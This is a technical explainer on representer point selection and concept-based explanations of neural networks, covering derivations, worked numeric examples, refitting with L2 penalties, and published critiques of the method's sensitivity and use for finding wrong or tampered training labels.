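# Representer points and concept completeness: explaining a neural network by its training examples and by concepts

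## Two ways to explain a network's prediction

Representer point selection and completeness-aware concept explanation are two methods for explaining the predictions of a trained neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Anyone can read a trained network's weights, but nobody can tell from them alone why the network classified a particular photograph as a deer. Representer point selection explains a prediction by writing the score behind it as a sum with one term for each training example. Completeness-aware concept explanation uses concepts, which are features that people can recognise, such as stripes or a grassy background, and measures whether a set of them is enough to recover the network's predictions. Chih-Kuan Yeh, Pradeep Ravikumar and colleagues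 at Carnegie Mellon University published the first method in 2018 and the second, with co-authors from Google, in 2019.

### One wrong answer, two questions

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, further trained an existing image classifier on Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs, until it labelled more than 90% of the test images correctly. The network mislabelled 15 of the 181 antelopes in the test set, 12 of them as deer.

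Someone who wants to repair the network may ask which training examples led to its mistakes. For all 12 pictures, the same four training images were among those that lowered the antelope score most. All four show antelopes, but their labels name another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the network learned from these labels to give "antelope" a low score when small antelopes appear beside something large, and they suggest cleaning the dataset or allowing several labels per picture. This diagnosis is plausible, but the four images explain only the low antelope score, not why the network chose "deer" over some other animal. Yeh and colleagues also don't report retraining the network without the four images, so we don't know whether that would have fixed the mistakes.

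A prediction can also be explained by the features the network used, of the kind people have names for. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) looks for such features, or concepts, in a network trained on the same photographs. One concept is the texture of grass, which matters for predicting squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another is an oval head with large round black eyes. A third is a more rectangular head, which antelopes share with bobcats, lions, tigers and gorillas. This kind of explanation describes what the network picks out in an image, regardless of which training examples it came from. It does not explain the 12 deer, because the 2019 experiment used a different network and scored concepts by class, not by picture.

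### Activations, logits and softmax

Both methods use the values a network computes internally. The network receives an image as a list of pixel values. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers that a chosen layer computes for an input x are its activations, written a(x). Everything after that layer is the head, H, so the whole model is f(x) = H(a(x)).

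In most classifiers the last layer is linear. It has one weight vector θ for each class, and the score it gives the class is the inner product

θ·a(x),

the sum of the products of matching entries. This score is the logit. An inner product also serves as a measure of similarity, because it equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) point in roughly the same direction and have inner product 4; (1, 2) and (2, −1) stand at right angles and have inner product 0. Length counts as well as direction, however. Doubling one vector doubles the product, so a high value can come from large activations and need not mean a close resemblance. Representer point selection compares the activations of a test image with those of a training image in this way, and the concept method compares them with a concept vector, a direction taken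 to stand for a concept.

Logits can be any positive or negative numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a picture of an antelope gets logits of 2 for deer, 1.5 for antelope and 0 for zebra. The exponentials are about 7.39, 4.48 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Explaining why the network mistook the antelope for a deer therefore requires explaining the deer logit as well as the antelope logit.

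### What training does to the last layer

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. For the picture above it is −ln 0.35, or about 1.05. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each quantity that could change. With softmax and cross-entropy, the slope for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Here the slopes are 0.57 for deer, −0.65 for antelope and 0.08 for zebra. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so training on this picture raises the antelope logit and lowers the other two. A picture that the network already classifies correctly and with confidence has slopes near zero, so training on it barely changes the weights.

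Training that follows the loss alone tends to produce large weights that fit accidents of the training set. L2 regularisation counters this with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, ‖θ‖². If the penalty applies to the last layer, training minimises

(1/n) Σ L_i + λ‖θ‖²,

where L_i is the loss on training example i, n is the number of examples, and λ > 0 sets how much the penalty counts. A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of this whole expression is zero. For the last layer that means

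(1/n) Σ ∂L_i/∂θ + 2λθ = 0.

At a stationary point, the pull of the training examples on the weights cancels the penalty's pull towards zero. Such a point may be a global minimum, only a local minimum, or a saddle point, where moving the weights in some directions would still lower the objective.

Ordinary training doesn't always end at such a point, though it often came close on small datasets. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, recalls that gradients often shrank to almost nothing by the end of training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images that were long the standard test problems. But he found that in a language model of 120 million parameters, the size of the gradient more than doubled late in training. Some of that increase could be sampling noise, because training computes each gradient on a small batch of the data. *Reevaluating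 Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) avoids this noise by measuring gradients over the full dataset. They fell on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT, hardly fell for GPT-2, and rose on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, while the networks were still improving.

Optimisers also differ in how they apply the penalty. AdamW, a common optimiser, shrinks the weights in a separate step, without the rescaling it applies to the gradient, so its updates would generally not settle at a stationary point of the expression above. Anyone using representer points therefore has to bring the network to a stationary point and check that it has reached one. Yeh and colleagues do this by optimising further after the main training, and this extra optimisation can be limited to the last layer.

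### The classical representer theorem

The idea of writing a prediction as a sum over training examples comes from the study of kernels and is much older than deep learning. A kernel is a function K(x, x') that measures the similarity of two inputs as an inner product of their feature vectors. For inputs with two entries, (x·x')² is a kernel because it equals the inner product of the inputs' feature vectors, where the feature vector of x is (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). We can compute (x·x')² without writing out these vectors. For many popular kernels, the feature vectors are infinitely long.

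If one of the two inputs stays fixed at a training point x_i, then K(x, x_i) is a function of x alone, centred on that point. Weighted sums of such functions, centred anywhere, make up the function space of the kernel. Every function f in the space has a norm ‖f‖, which plays the part that the length of the weight vector plays in a linear model. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, considered the problem of finding the best f by two criteria at once: a cost that depends on f only through its values at the training points, and a penalty that strictly increases with ‖f‖. They proved that every solution has the form

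f(x) = Σ α_i K(x, x_i).

The best regularised function is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points, even though there may be infinitely many other points where a kernel could be centred.

The proof splits any candidate f into a part built from kernels at the training points and a remainder v at right angles to all of them. The value of f at a training point is its inner product with the kernel centred there, so v doesn't affect that value. Removing a nonzero v therefore reduces the norm, and with it the penalty, without changing the loss, so a solution has no remainder. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba had proved the case of squared errors and a squared norm in 1971; the later version allows any loss, convex or not. The theorem gives the form of the solution, but we still have to compute the numbers α_i for each problem.

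A deep network does not meet the representer theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes a kernel fixed in advance, whereas a network learns its features, so its measure of similarity between two images depends on the training data. The usual penalty on a network's weights is also not the norm of a function in any space defined by such a kernel. Finally, the theorem describes a minimum, and Yeh and colleagues point out that a global minimum of a deep network's loss is difficult or impossible to find. The most serious of these problems is that the features are learned. Freezing every layer below the last avoids it, because the last layer is then a linear model on fixed activations, with the kernel a(x)·a(x'). Yeh and colleagues' theorem for deep networks uses this fact and requires only a stationary point.

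### Explaining a model or building one that explains itself

Both methods can start from a network already trained for accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that this is the wrong starting point for high-stakes decisions. She notes that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that even an explanation that matches the predictions well can misdescribe how the model computes them. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a rule that uses only race could mimic the predictions well, even though the model doesn't use race. She recommends models that people can follow from the outset, such as short lists of rules.

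For a long time, large language models had no such alternative. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model with a layer of concepts directly before the layer that computes the logits. Each logit is exactly the sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder, which is also reported. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Its explanations by training examples are more limited. The system retrieves examples whose internal representations resemble that of the output, and Madsen and colleagues state that they make no claim about influence. Methods applied after training remain the only option for the many networks built without such a layer. The border between the two approaches is not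 sharp, because Yeh and colleagues also describe training with the L2 penalty from the start as a way to get an interpretable model, although the penalty only provides a sum over training examples and leaves the layers underneath as opaque as before.

A heat map, the most familiar kind of explanation, marks the pixels or words to which an output is most sensitive. It identifies neither a training example nor a concept. It shows where in the input the evidence lies, but not how the network uses that evidence. For example, Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

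### Adding up, and what would change

An explanation that breaks a prediction into parts can meet two standards. One is additivity, which means that the scores of the parts sum to the prediction. At a stationary point, representer values sum to the logit. The concept scores in Yeh and colleagues' 2019 paper also have a fixed sum, but that sum measures accuracy over many images, so the scores do not add up to the logit for any single image.

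The other standard is counterfactual: changing a part should change the prediction by as much as the part's score suggests. For a training example, the direct test is to leave it out, retrain from scratch and compare the predictions. *STRIDE* (2026) defines an example's exact effect this way, and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats the resulting change in the loss on the test input as the natural ground truth. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since each example needs its own training run.

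Scores can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, suppose a model with a single weight θ predicts θx, and its training set consists of two identical examples, both with x = 1 and the correct answer 1. Training minimises the sum of ½(θx − 1)² over the examples plus a penalty of 0.05θ². The solution is θ = 0.952, which is also the prediction at x = 1. Because the examples are identical, an additive explanation gives each of them a score of 0.476. But if one is deleted and the model is retrained, the prediction drops only to 0.909, because the remaining copy is enough to keep θ close to 1. That change of 0.043 is less than a tenth of the deleted example's score. If both are deleted before retraining, the prediction falls by 0.952 to zero, which is eleven times the sum of the changes from deleting each one separately.

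The score of 0.476 correctly describes an example's contribution to the trained model's output, but it is badly wrong as a prediction of what deleting that example alone would do. The last deletion also shows that the effect of removing several examples need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one. Many attribution methods assume that it does. This lets them find the most influential group by sorting the examples by score, but it ignores interactions such as those between duplicates.

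The counterfactual test takes much less computation for concepts than for training examples, because it requires no retraining. One edits the activations to weaken or remove the concept, runs the head again and looks at the output. The edit is the difficult part. Madsen and colleagues require that the scores predict the change before anyone makes it, and that the edited activations be of a kind that occurred in training. If they are not, the new output may show only how the head behaves on activations that no image would produce.

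## Representer points: a prediction as a sum over training examples

If a network's last layer is trained with an L2 penalty on its weights and has reached a stationary point, each logit equals a sum with one term per training example. Yeh and colleagues proved this in a few lines as Theorem 3.1 of their 2018 paper.

### From a zero gradient to a sum

Let θ_j be the last layer's weight vector for class j. Training example i has activations a_i just before that layer, so its logit for class j is z_ij = θ_j·a_i. At a stationary point, the gradient of the penalised loss in θ_j is zero:

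(1/n) Σ ∂L_i/∂θ_j + 2λθ_j = 0.

Solving for the weights gives

θ_j = −(1/(2λn)) Σ ∂L_i/∂θ_j.

The loss L_i depends on θ_j only through the logit z_ij, and the slope of θ_j·a_i with respect to θ_j is a_i. By the chain rule, ∂L_i/∂θ_j is therefore the slope of the loss in the logit, a single number, times the vector a_i. So

θ_j = Σ α_ij a_i, where α_ij = −(1/(2λn)) ∂L_i/∂z_ij.

The weight vector for class j is a weighted sum of the training examples' activations. Taking the inner product of both sides with the activations a_t of a test input gives

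θ_j·a_t = Σ α_ij (a_i·a_t).

The left side is the test input's logit for class j, and each term on the right is a representer value. Its first factor, α_ij, is the training example's global importance for class j, which is the same for every test input. The second factor measures how similar the training and test inputs are in the last layer. Both factors have to be large for the example to contribute much. Yeh and colleagues call a training example excitatory if its representer value is positive, which raises the logit, and inhibitory if the value is negative, which lowers it.

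Conventions differ between papers. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) writes the penalty as λ/2 times the squared weights, so its formula for α lacks the factor of 2. It also uses "representer value" for α alone.

Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for a stationary point of the whole network, but the proof uses only the gradient in the last layer. The lower layers need not be at a stationary point, and the loss need not be convex. We can compute α_ij only after training, because it depends on the slopes of the loss at the trained weights.

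In practice, the gradient is never exactly zero. A leftover gradient g_j adds a term g_j·a_t/(2λ) to the sum. With λ = 0.001, a value Yeh and colleagues use, this multiplies the leftover gradient by 500. They therefore require a very precise stationary point and finish training with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss, or with a line search, which tries different step sizes. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, the scores are likely to be poor without this extra optimisation.

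These scores are not the only ones that add up to the prediction. A ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers, has 2,048 activations before its last layer, and training sets usually contain many more images than that. The vectors a_i are then linearly dependent, so infinitely many sets of coefficients give the same θ_j. For instance, if two training examples are identical, one could assign their combined score entirely to the first. The theorem's coefficients come from each example's own loss, so identical examples with identical labels always receive identical scores. This is a sensible choice, but other coefficients that give the same θ_j could be chosen for a different purpose.

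### Two training points worked by hand

Suppose a model has two activations and one output, θ·a. Its training set contains a_1 = (1, 0) with target 1 and a_2 = (0, 1) with target −1. The loss is ½(θ·a − y)² and λ = 0.25, so training minimises

½[½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ + 1)²] + 0.25(θ₁² + θ₂²).

The slope in θ₁ is ½(θ₁ − 1) + ½θ₁, which is zero at θ₁ = 0.5. Similarly, θ₂ = −0.5. The penalty keeps the outputs for the two training points at 0.5 and −0.5, halfway to their targets.

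The slope of this loss with respect to the output is the output minus the target, which is −0.5 for the first point and 0.5 for the second. The factor 1/(2λn) is 1/(2 × 0.25 × 2) = 1, so negating the slopes and multiplying by this factor gives α = (0.5, −0.5). The sum α_1a_1 + α_2a_2 is then (0.5, −0.5), which equals θ, in agreement with the theorem.

A test input with activations (0.8, 0.6) has inner products of 0.8 with the first training point and 0.6 with the second. The first point's representer value is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it is excitatory. The second's is −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3, so it is inhibitory. The two values sum to 0.1, the same result as computing θ·a_t directly.

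If we add a third training point with the same activations as the test input, (0.8, 0.6), and a target of 0.1, and lower λ to 1/6 to keep λn the same, the weights don't change, because the model already outputs 0.1 for this point. The slope of its loss is zero, so α_3 and its representer value are both zero, even though no other training point is as similar to the test input. Representer values reflect how much each point's loss keeps the weights away from zero, and a point that the model fits exactly has no such effect.

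### What the coefficients measure in a classifier

Since the slope of the cross-entropy loss in a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, the coefficient is

α_ij = (1[y_i = j] − p_ij)/(2λn),

where p_ij is the probability that the network gives class j for training example i, and 1[y_i = j] is 1 if the example's label is j and 0 otherwise. If the antelope picture from the softmax example is in the training set, its coefficients are −0.57 for deer, 0.65 for antelope and −0.08 for zebra, apart from the common factor 1/(2λn).

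These three numbers sum to zero, as do the coefficients of every other training example, so the logits of any input also sum to zero. Adding the same constant to every logit would not change the softmax probabilities, but the penalty determines that constant, so it makes sense to explain the value of a single logit.

An example that the network fits well has a small coefficient. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the coefficient for that class is 0.001 before scaling; if it gives 0.1, the coefficient is 0.9, 900 times as large. Typical, easy images therefore tend to have small coefficients, and difficult or wrongly labelled images tend to have large ones. The coefficients can't all be zero, though, because the weights would then be zero too and the network couldn't tell the classes apart, so the penalty always leaves some error on the training set.

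Many small terms can also add up to most of the logit. Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DualXDA* by setting all but the largest coefficients to zero. On MNIST and on Animals with Attributes 2, a newer version of the animal photographs, the resulting last layer no longer matched the original network well, even with the mildest cut they tried. Accuracy fell less severely on CIFAR-10. A display of the top three or four training images may therefore cover only a small part of the sum, and it would help readers if the display included the share those images account for.

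Their own method gets short lists by changing the loss, replacing the last layer with a support vector machine. This is a linear classifier whose loss is exactly zero once the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by a fixed margin. The loss has zero slope for training examples beyond the margin, so they drop out of the sum. With cross-entropy, no example drops out, because the predicted probability never reaches 1.

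The sign of a representer value often carries less information than the words "excitatory" and "inhibitory" suggest. In many networks the last activations come out of a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the inner product a_i·a_t is never negative. If each training example also has one definite label, the coefficient 1[y_i = j] − p_ij is positive when the label is j and negative otherwise. Every example labelled j is then excitatory for class j, and every other example is inhibitory, unless the inner product is zero and the example has no effect. The label alone therefore gives the sign of any nonzero value, and the network determines only its size, and hence the ranking.

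Most last layers also add a constant bias b_j to the logit for class j. If the penalty doesn't cover the bias, the representer values sum to θ_j·a_t, and b_j is not attributed to any training example. At a stationary point, the zero gradient in the bias implies only that the coefficients α_ij for class j sum to zero. Yolcu and colleagues point out that one can append a constant activation of 1 to every input and treat the bias as one more weight, so that the penalty applies to it too. The bias then equals the sum of the coefficients, each inner product grows by 1, and the representer values again add up to the whole logit.

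### Explaining a network that is already trained

Many existing networks were trained without an L2 penalty on the last layer. Retraining with the penalty might change the network's predictions, in which case the new representer points would not explain the original network. Yeh and colleagues therefore refit only the last layer with an L2 penalty, starting from the original weights and training it to match the original network's outputs instead of the labels.

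For this they need a convex loss whose minimisation always reproduces the original network's outputs after an output function such as softmax. They call such a loss "suitable" to that function. For softmax they use the cross-entropy between the original probabilities q_ij and the refitted probabilities p_ij. Its derivative with respect to a logit is p_ij − q_ij, which is zero for every class only if the two sets of probabilities agree.

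They also give a suitable loss for ReLU, which makes it possible to explain a unit in a hidden layer. If the unit's value before the ReLU was z₀ in the original and is z after refitting, the loss is

½ max(z, 0)·z − max(z₀, 0)·z.

When z₀ is positive, the minimum is at z = z₀. When z₀ is zero or negative, every z ≤ 0 is a minimum, and the ReLU maps them all to zero.

Both losses are convex in the weights of the refitted layer. With the penalty added, the refit has exactly one solution, so it can't end at a saddle point or depend on where it starts. The theorem then applies to the refitted layer, and for softmax the coefficients are

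α_ij = (q_ij − p_ij)/(2λn).

This formula looks like the earlier one, but its coefficients have a different meaning. Without the penalty, the original weights would be a perfect solution and every gap q_ij − p_ij would be zero. The penalty creates the gaps by pulling the weights towards zero. A coefficient therefore measures how far the penalty has moved the network's output on a training example from the original output, rather than how badly the network fits the example's label, which plays no direct part in the refit.

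In the two-point example, suppose the original model has θ = (1, −1), which fits both targets exactly and outputs 0.2 for the test input (0.8, 0.6). Refitting it to its own outputs of 1 and −1 with λ = 0.25 is the same problem as before, so the refitted weights are (0.5, −0.5). The representer values are again 0.4 and −0.3. They sum to the refitted model's output of 0.1, which is half the original's. A smaller λ brings the two outputs closer together but can make the refit slower. *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) objects that the explanations belong to the refitted model and change with λ.

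In 2018, Yeh and colleagues checked their refit on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, using CIFAR-10 and λ = 0.001. The procedure took less than a minute. The softmax probabilities computed from the sum over training examples had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's actual probabilities, on both training and test images. This correlation is limited evidence for the refit. If the actual probabilities came from the refitted network, the theorem guarantees the match, and the correlation only confirms that the refit converged. If they came from the original network, most of them lie close to 0 or 1, so the correlation would be high even if the two networks disagreed about the uncertain images. Yolcu and colleagues later provided stronger evidence by comparing original and refitted networks directly on three image datasets. They found that the last-layer weights, logits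 and predicted classes were similar.

### Finding wrong labels

In their main quantitative test in 2018, Yeh and colleagues simulated the repair of a mislabeled dataset. They took the automobile and horse images from CIFAR-10, flipped 40% of the labels, and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell the two classes apart. Its test accuracy was 0.55, hardly better than guessing. A simulated user then inspected the training images in a given order and corrected every wrong label. After each stage, the researchers retrained the model and measured its accuracy. They repeated the test on five random splits of the data.

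One order ranked the training images by the size of α_ij for the label each image carried. Another used influence functions, which use derivatives of the loss to estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted for more or less. Checking the images in either order uncovered about the same number of flipped labels, and more than a random order did. Ordering by α_ij led to higher test accuracy.

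The formula for α shows why this order works, and why we learn little from the test about representer points in particular. For an image's own label the coefficient is (1 − p)/(2λn), where p is the probability that the model gives that label. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p. Both rise as p falls, so sorting by the coefficient gives the same order as sorting by the model's loss on each image, which doesn't require the representer theorem. The test also doesn't use the similarity a_i·a_t, which turns a global score into an explanation of one prediction.

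Finding more wrong labels also doesn't always improve accuracy more. In an earlier version of the test, which used handwritten ones and sevens, inspecting 15% of the data in an order based on loss or influence functions found more wrong labels than inspecting it in random order, but retraining gave higher accuracy with the random order. A reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper noticed this, found it counterintuitive, and asked for a discussion of the results.

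Later tests were less favourable. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a 56-layer network on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels. They changed each one to the wrong class with the highest probability under a correctly trained model. The first 20% of the representer ranking contained less than half of the wrong labels, and influence functions did no better. Their own method, TracIn, which compares gradients at several moments during training, found more than 80%.

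A likely reason is that the network had memorised the wrong labels, since its accuracy on the damaged training set was 99.6%. Once a network gives a wrong label a high probability, 1 − p is small for that image too, and the image no longer stands out. The logistic regression of 2018 probably had less capacity to memorise. Yolcu and colleagues also found representer points weak at detecting wrong labels on Animals with Attributes 2, where most of the other methods did reasonably well. But when Sui and colleagues repeated the automobile-and-horse test with a small ResNet and 20 to 30% of labels flipped, representer points again clearly beat a random order. The ranking is therefore useful when the model has not fitted the wrong labels, so it helps to check the training accuracy before using it.

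### Looking at the training images

Yeh and colleagues also showed the highest-ranked training images for individual predictions. They used the ResNet-50 that had mistaken antelopes for deer, and refitted its last layer to the network's own outputs. For a photograph of three grizzly bears, representer points and influence functions both returned similar-looking bears as positive examples. For a photograph of a rhino, influence functions returned nothing useful, while the representer method returned rhinos as excitatory images and similar-looking elephants and zebras as inhibitory ones.

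Yeh and colleagues stress that the excitatory images all share the test image's class and the inhibitory ones all belong to other classes. We should expect this from the formula. A ResNet's last activations are averages of ReLU outputs, so none is negative, and the sign of each training image's contribution depends on q_ij − p_ij. In the refit, the penalty tends to lower the probability of the class that the network favours and raise the others, so this difference is usually positive for that class and negative elsewhere. The pattern is not strictly guaranteed, as it would be with definite labels, but we learn little about the network from it.

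The antelopes mistaken for deer are more informative, because what matters there is which images ranked highest, and the same four were among the top inhibitory images for all 12. The network made the same kind of mistake on its training data, where it misclassified 8 of the 863 antelopes, 6 of them as deer.

Since the refit doesn't use labels, the misleading labels on the four images can only have affected the results through the original network. The four images may also appear in all 12 lists simply because they have very large α_ij values, which would rank them near the top for almost any test image of the class. Sui and colleagues found that rankings do tend to repeat within a class.

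The theorem would also allow a direct answer to the question of why "deer" won. The difference between two logits is itself a sum over training examples, in which example i contributes

(α_i,deer − α_i,antelope)(a_i·a_t).

Suppose a network trained on definite labels gives a training image labelled "zebra" a higher probability of being an antelope than a deer. That image then lowers the antelope logit more than the deer logit, so it favours deer over antelope.

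The paper's reviewers disagreed about how much such images explain. One doubted that they explain anything about an individual test image, since the viewer comes up with the explanation, and recommended presenting the method as a debugging tool. This reviewer also wanted heat maps that mark what makes an image inhibitory, such as the unlabelled antelopes. Another reviewer proposed removing the highest-ranked examples, retraining, and seeing when the prediction changes.

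The published paper contains a partial step towards such heat maps. A sensitivity map, a common kind of heat map, shows the slope of a logit with respect to each pixel of the test image. Because the logit is a sum over training examples, its slopes are too, so the map splits into one map per training example. For a photograph of a zebra, the full map highlighted the face. Of the four most influential training images, the one with the clearest zebra face produced the map that focused most on the face, while the maps from the other three put relatively more weight on the background. These maps cover only the test image. Yolcu and colleagues have since computed two heat maps for each pair of training and test images, marking the relevant areas in both.

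### Speed, and what it costs

In 2018, the clearest advantage of representer points over influence functions was speed. Yeh and colleagues timed both methods on 50 random test images, scoring every training image for each one. On CIFAR-10, influence functions took an average of 267 seconds per test image, with a standard deviation almost as large. Representer points took 0.10 seconds per image, after a single refit of about 7 seconds. At these rates, all 50 images would take around 12 seconds with representer points, including the refit, and 3.7 hours with influence functions. On Animals with Attributes, influence functions took 173 seconds per image and representer points took 0.19 seconds, after a refit of about 12 seconds. Once the training set's activations are stored, each new explanation needs only one inner product per training example.

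*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes a later approximation that speeds up influence functions by three to four orders of magnitude. The original algorithm is still slow. Yolcu and colleagues needed 35 minutes per test image on Animals with Attributes 2, even though they applied it only to the last layer.

Yeh and colleagues also found that for more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the influence of every training image was exactly zero. They used influence functions to explain the loss on the test image, which is almost flat where the network is confident and correct. Representer values explain the logit, which stays large in such cases, so they still rank the training images. However, an "excitatory" example isn't necessarily helpful. Garima and colleagues point out that when the network misclassifies an input, the examples that raise the predicted class's logit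 push the network towards the error.

The method is fast mostly because it treats every layer below the last as fixed. But those layers also learned from the training data, and they determine which images count as similar. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists this as a disadvantage compared with influence functions, which can take the entire model into account. This limitation matters when someone has tampered with the training data. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* cites experiments on a single architecture and dataset in which some attacks were clearly visible in the last layer and others only in the first.

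## When representer points describe the wrong model or the whole class

Representer values add up to the refitted network's logit, which may differ from the original network's. Sui and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on a 20-layer ResNet that tells cars from horses in CIFAR-10. The list of top training images changed a great deal with the refit's regularization strength λ, but hardly changed between test images with the same predicted class.

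### A different λ gives a different list

For one photograph of a car, refitting the last layer with four values of λ between 0.00001 and 0.1 produced four lists of the top three training images. The lists contain eight different images in total, and none of the three images for the smallest λ appears in any other list.

The usual check, the correlation between the sum over training examples and the prediction, doesn't reveal the problem, because it was 0.999 for every λ tested in this range. Correlation also ignores scale. In the two-point example from the previous section, the refit halves every output of the original model, yet the correlation is still exactly 1. We therefore can't use a high correlation to determine which of the four lists explains the original network.

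The formula for the refit, α_ij = (q_ij − p_ij)/(2λn), suggests why λ matters. When λ is small, the penalty shrinks the logits only slightly. This changes probabilities near 0.5 much more than those near 0 or 1, so images the network is unsure about tend to get the largest coefficients. When λ is very large, the refitted weights approach zero and each of ten classes gets a probability near 0.1. For every training image that the original network confidently placed in class j, q_ij − p_ij is then about 0.9. These images have nearly equal coefficients, so the inner product a_i·a_t determines their ranking.

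*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) reports experiments that show the same trade-off between global importance and similarity. The researchers gave 20 or 50 CIFAR-10 training images a trigger, a visible mark that teaches the network to misclassify test images carrying it. They then used representer points to find the training images behind these mistakes. The table gives the percentage of selected images that carried the mark when the selection was just large enough to include a little over half of all marked images.

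| λ | 20 marked images | 50 marked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 11.9 | 68.9 | 97.8 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 99.9 |
| 3,000 | 4.8 | 95.2 |

A small λ, which Yeh and colleagues recommend to stay close to the original network, failed almost completely here. The best value for 50 marked images did badly for 20, and the researchers could find the best value only because they knew which images they had marked. λ mattered much less on ImageNet and on a set of handwritten digits, where they added up the scores of all images from one web source or one writer.

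The theorem gives no basis for choosing λ when a network was trained without an L2 penalty. If the original training included the penalty, λ is part of the model and no refit is needed. For a similar reason, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* suggests that representer points could count as an intrinsic method, meaning one that depends on how the model was built.

### One list for a whole class

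Sui and colleagues then kept λ fixed and explained the predictions for four different cars. All four had the same top three training images, in the same order. The four cars also shared a top image at each of five values of λ from 0.001 to 10, although that image changed with λ.

This happens because test images of one class often have similar activations in the last layer. Suppose two training images have activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), with coefficients of 1.5 and 1. A test image with activations (10, 1) matches the first training image, and its representer values are 1.5 × 101 = 151.5 and 1 × 99 = 99. A test image with activations (10, −1) matches the second training image, but its values are 148.5 and 101, so the first training image still has the larger value. The similarities differ by only 2%, too little to offset a 50% difference in the coefficients. In a real network the coefficients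 can differ by a factor of several hundred.

Sui and colleagues identify the product α_i a_i as the dominant term. It is the gradient of one example's loss, up to a constant factor, and it doesn't depend on the test input. Its size depends on the length of a_i as well as the coefficient α_i, which may be why a large λ didn't help with the four cars. Even with equal coefficients, a training image with large activations can outrank the others for every test image of the class.

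*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* found the same problem with all ten CIFAR-10 classes. At λ = 0.003, two unmarked test images with the same predicted class often shared more than 70% of their selected training images. The problem might be worse with only two classes, since that task does little to make the network distinguish between different cars. Raising λ gives similarity more weight, but it also moves the refitted network further from the original, so one can't keep raising λ until the lists become specific.

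Another option is to remove the training examples that the model misclassifies, because their large losses put them near the top of many lists, but the lists can still repeat. Garima and colleagues removed these examples when they displayed results from their own method. Sui and colleagues did the same for a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. In the examples they print, all four positive test reviews still received the same three training reviews, and both negative ones received another three.

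They also took three training reviews, replaced one word in each with a near-synonym, such as "good" with "great", and used the altered reviews as test inputs. Influence functions ranked the unaltered review first every time, and representer points never did. Well-fitted examples have small coefficients, so this isn't necessarily an error in the sum, but users can't expect to find the closest match at the top of the list.

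The four training images listed for the mislabelled antelopes don't explain the mistakes if they also rank near the top for the 166 antelopes the network labelled correctly.

### A sum without the refit

Sui and colleagues derived a different sum to avoid both problems, RPS-LJE ("representer point selection via local Jacobian expansion"). It uses the original weights and needs neither a refit nor a λ.

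Take a model with one logit, θ·a(x), and let θ₀ be its trained last-layer weights. Let g_i(θ) be the gradient of the loss on training example i. The derivation assumes that θ₀ is close to a stationary point of the original training loss:

(1/n) Σ g_i(θ₀) ≈ 0.

Now choose other weights θ₁ near θ₀. The Hessian, H, relates the gradients at these two points. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, here taken at θ₁, with one row and one column for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight changes. For a small step, the gradient changes by about H times the step, so

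(1/n) Σ g_i(θ₀) ≈ (1/n) Σ g_i(θ₁) + H(θ₀ − θ₁).

The left side is about zero. Solving for the original weights gives

θ₀ ≈ θ₁ − H⁻¹ (1/n) Σ g_i(θ₁),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. By the chain rule, g_i(θ₁) = s_i a_i, where s_i is the slope of the loss in the logit. Taking the inner product with the test activations a_t then gives a sum over training examples:

θ₀·a_t ≈ Σ (1/n)[θ₁·a_t − s_i (a_i·H⁻¹a_t)].

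Sui and colleagues find θ₁ by taking one small gradient step from θ₀ in the direction that raises the loss.

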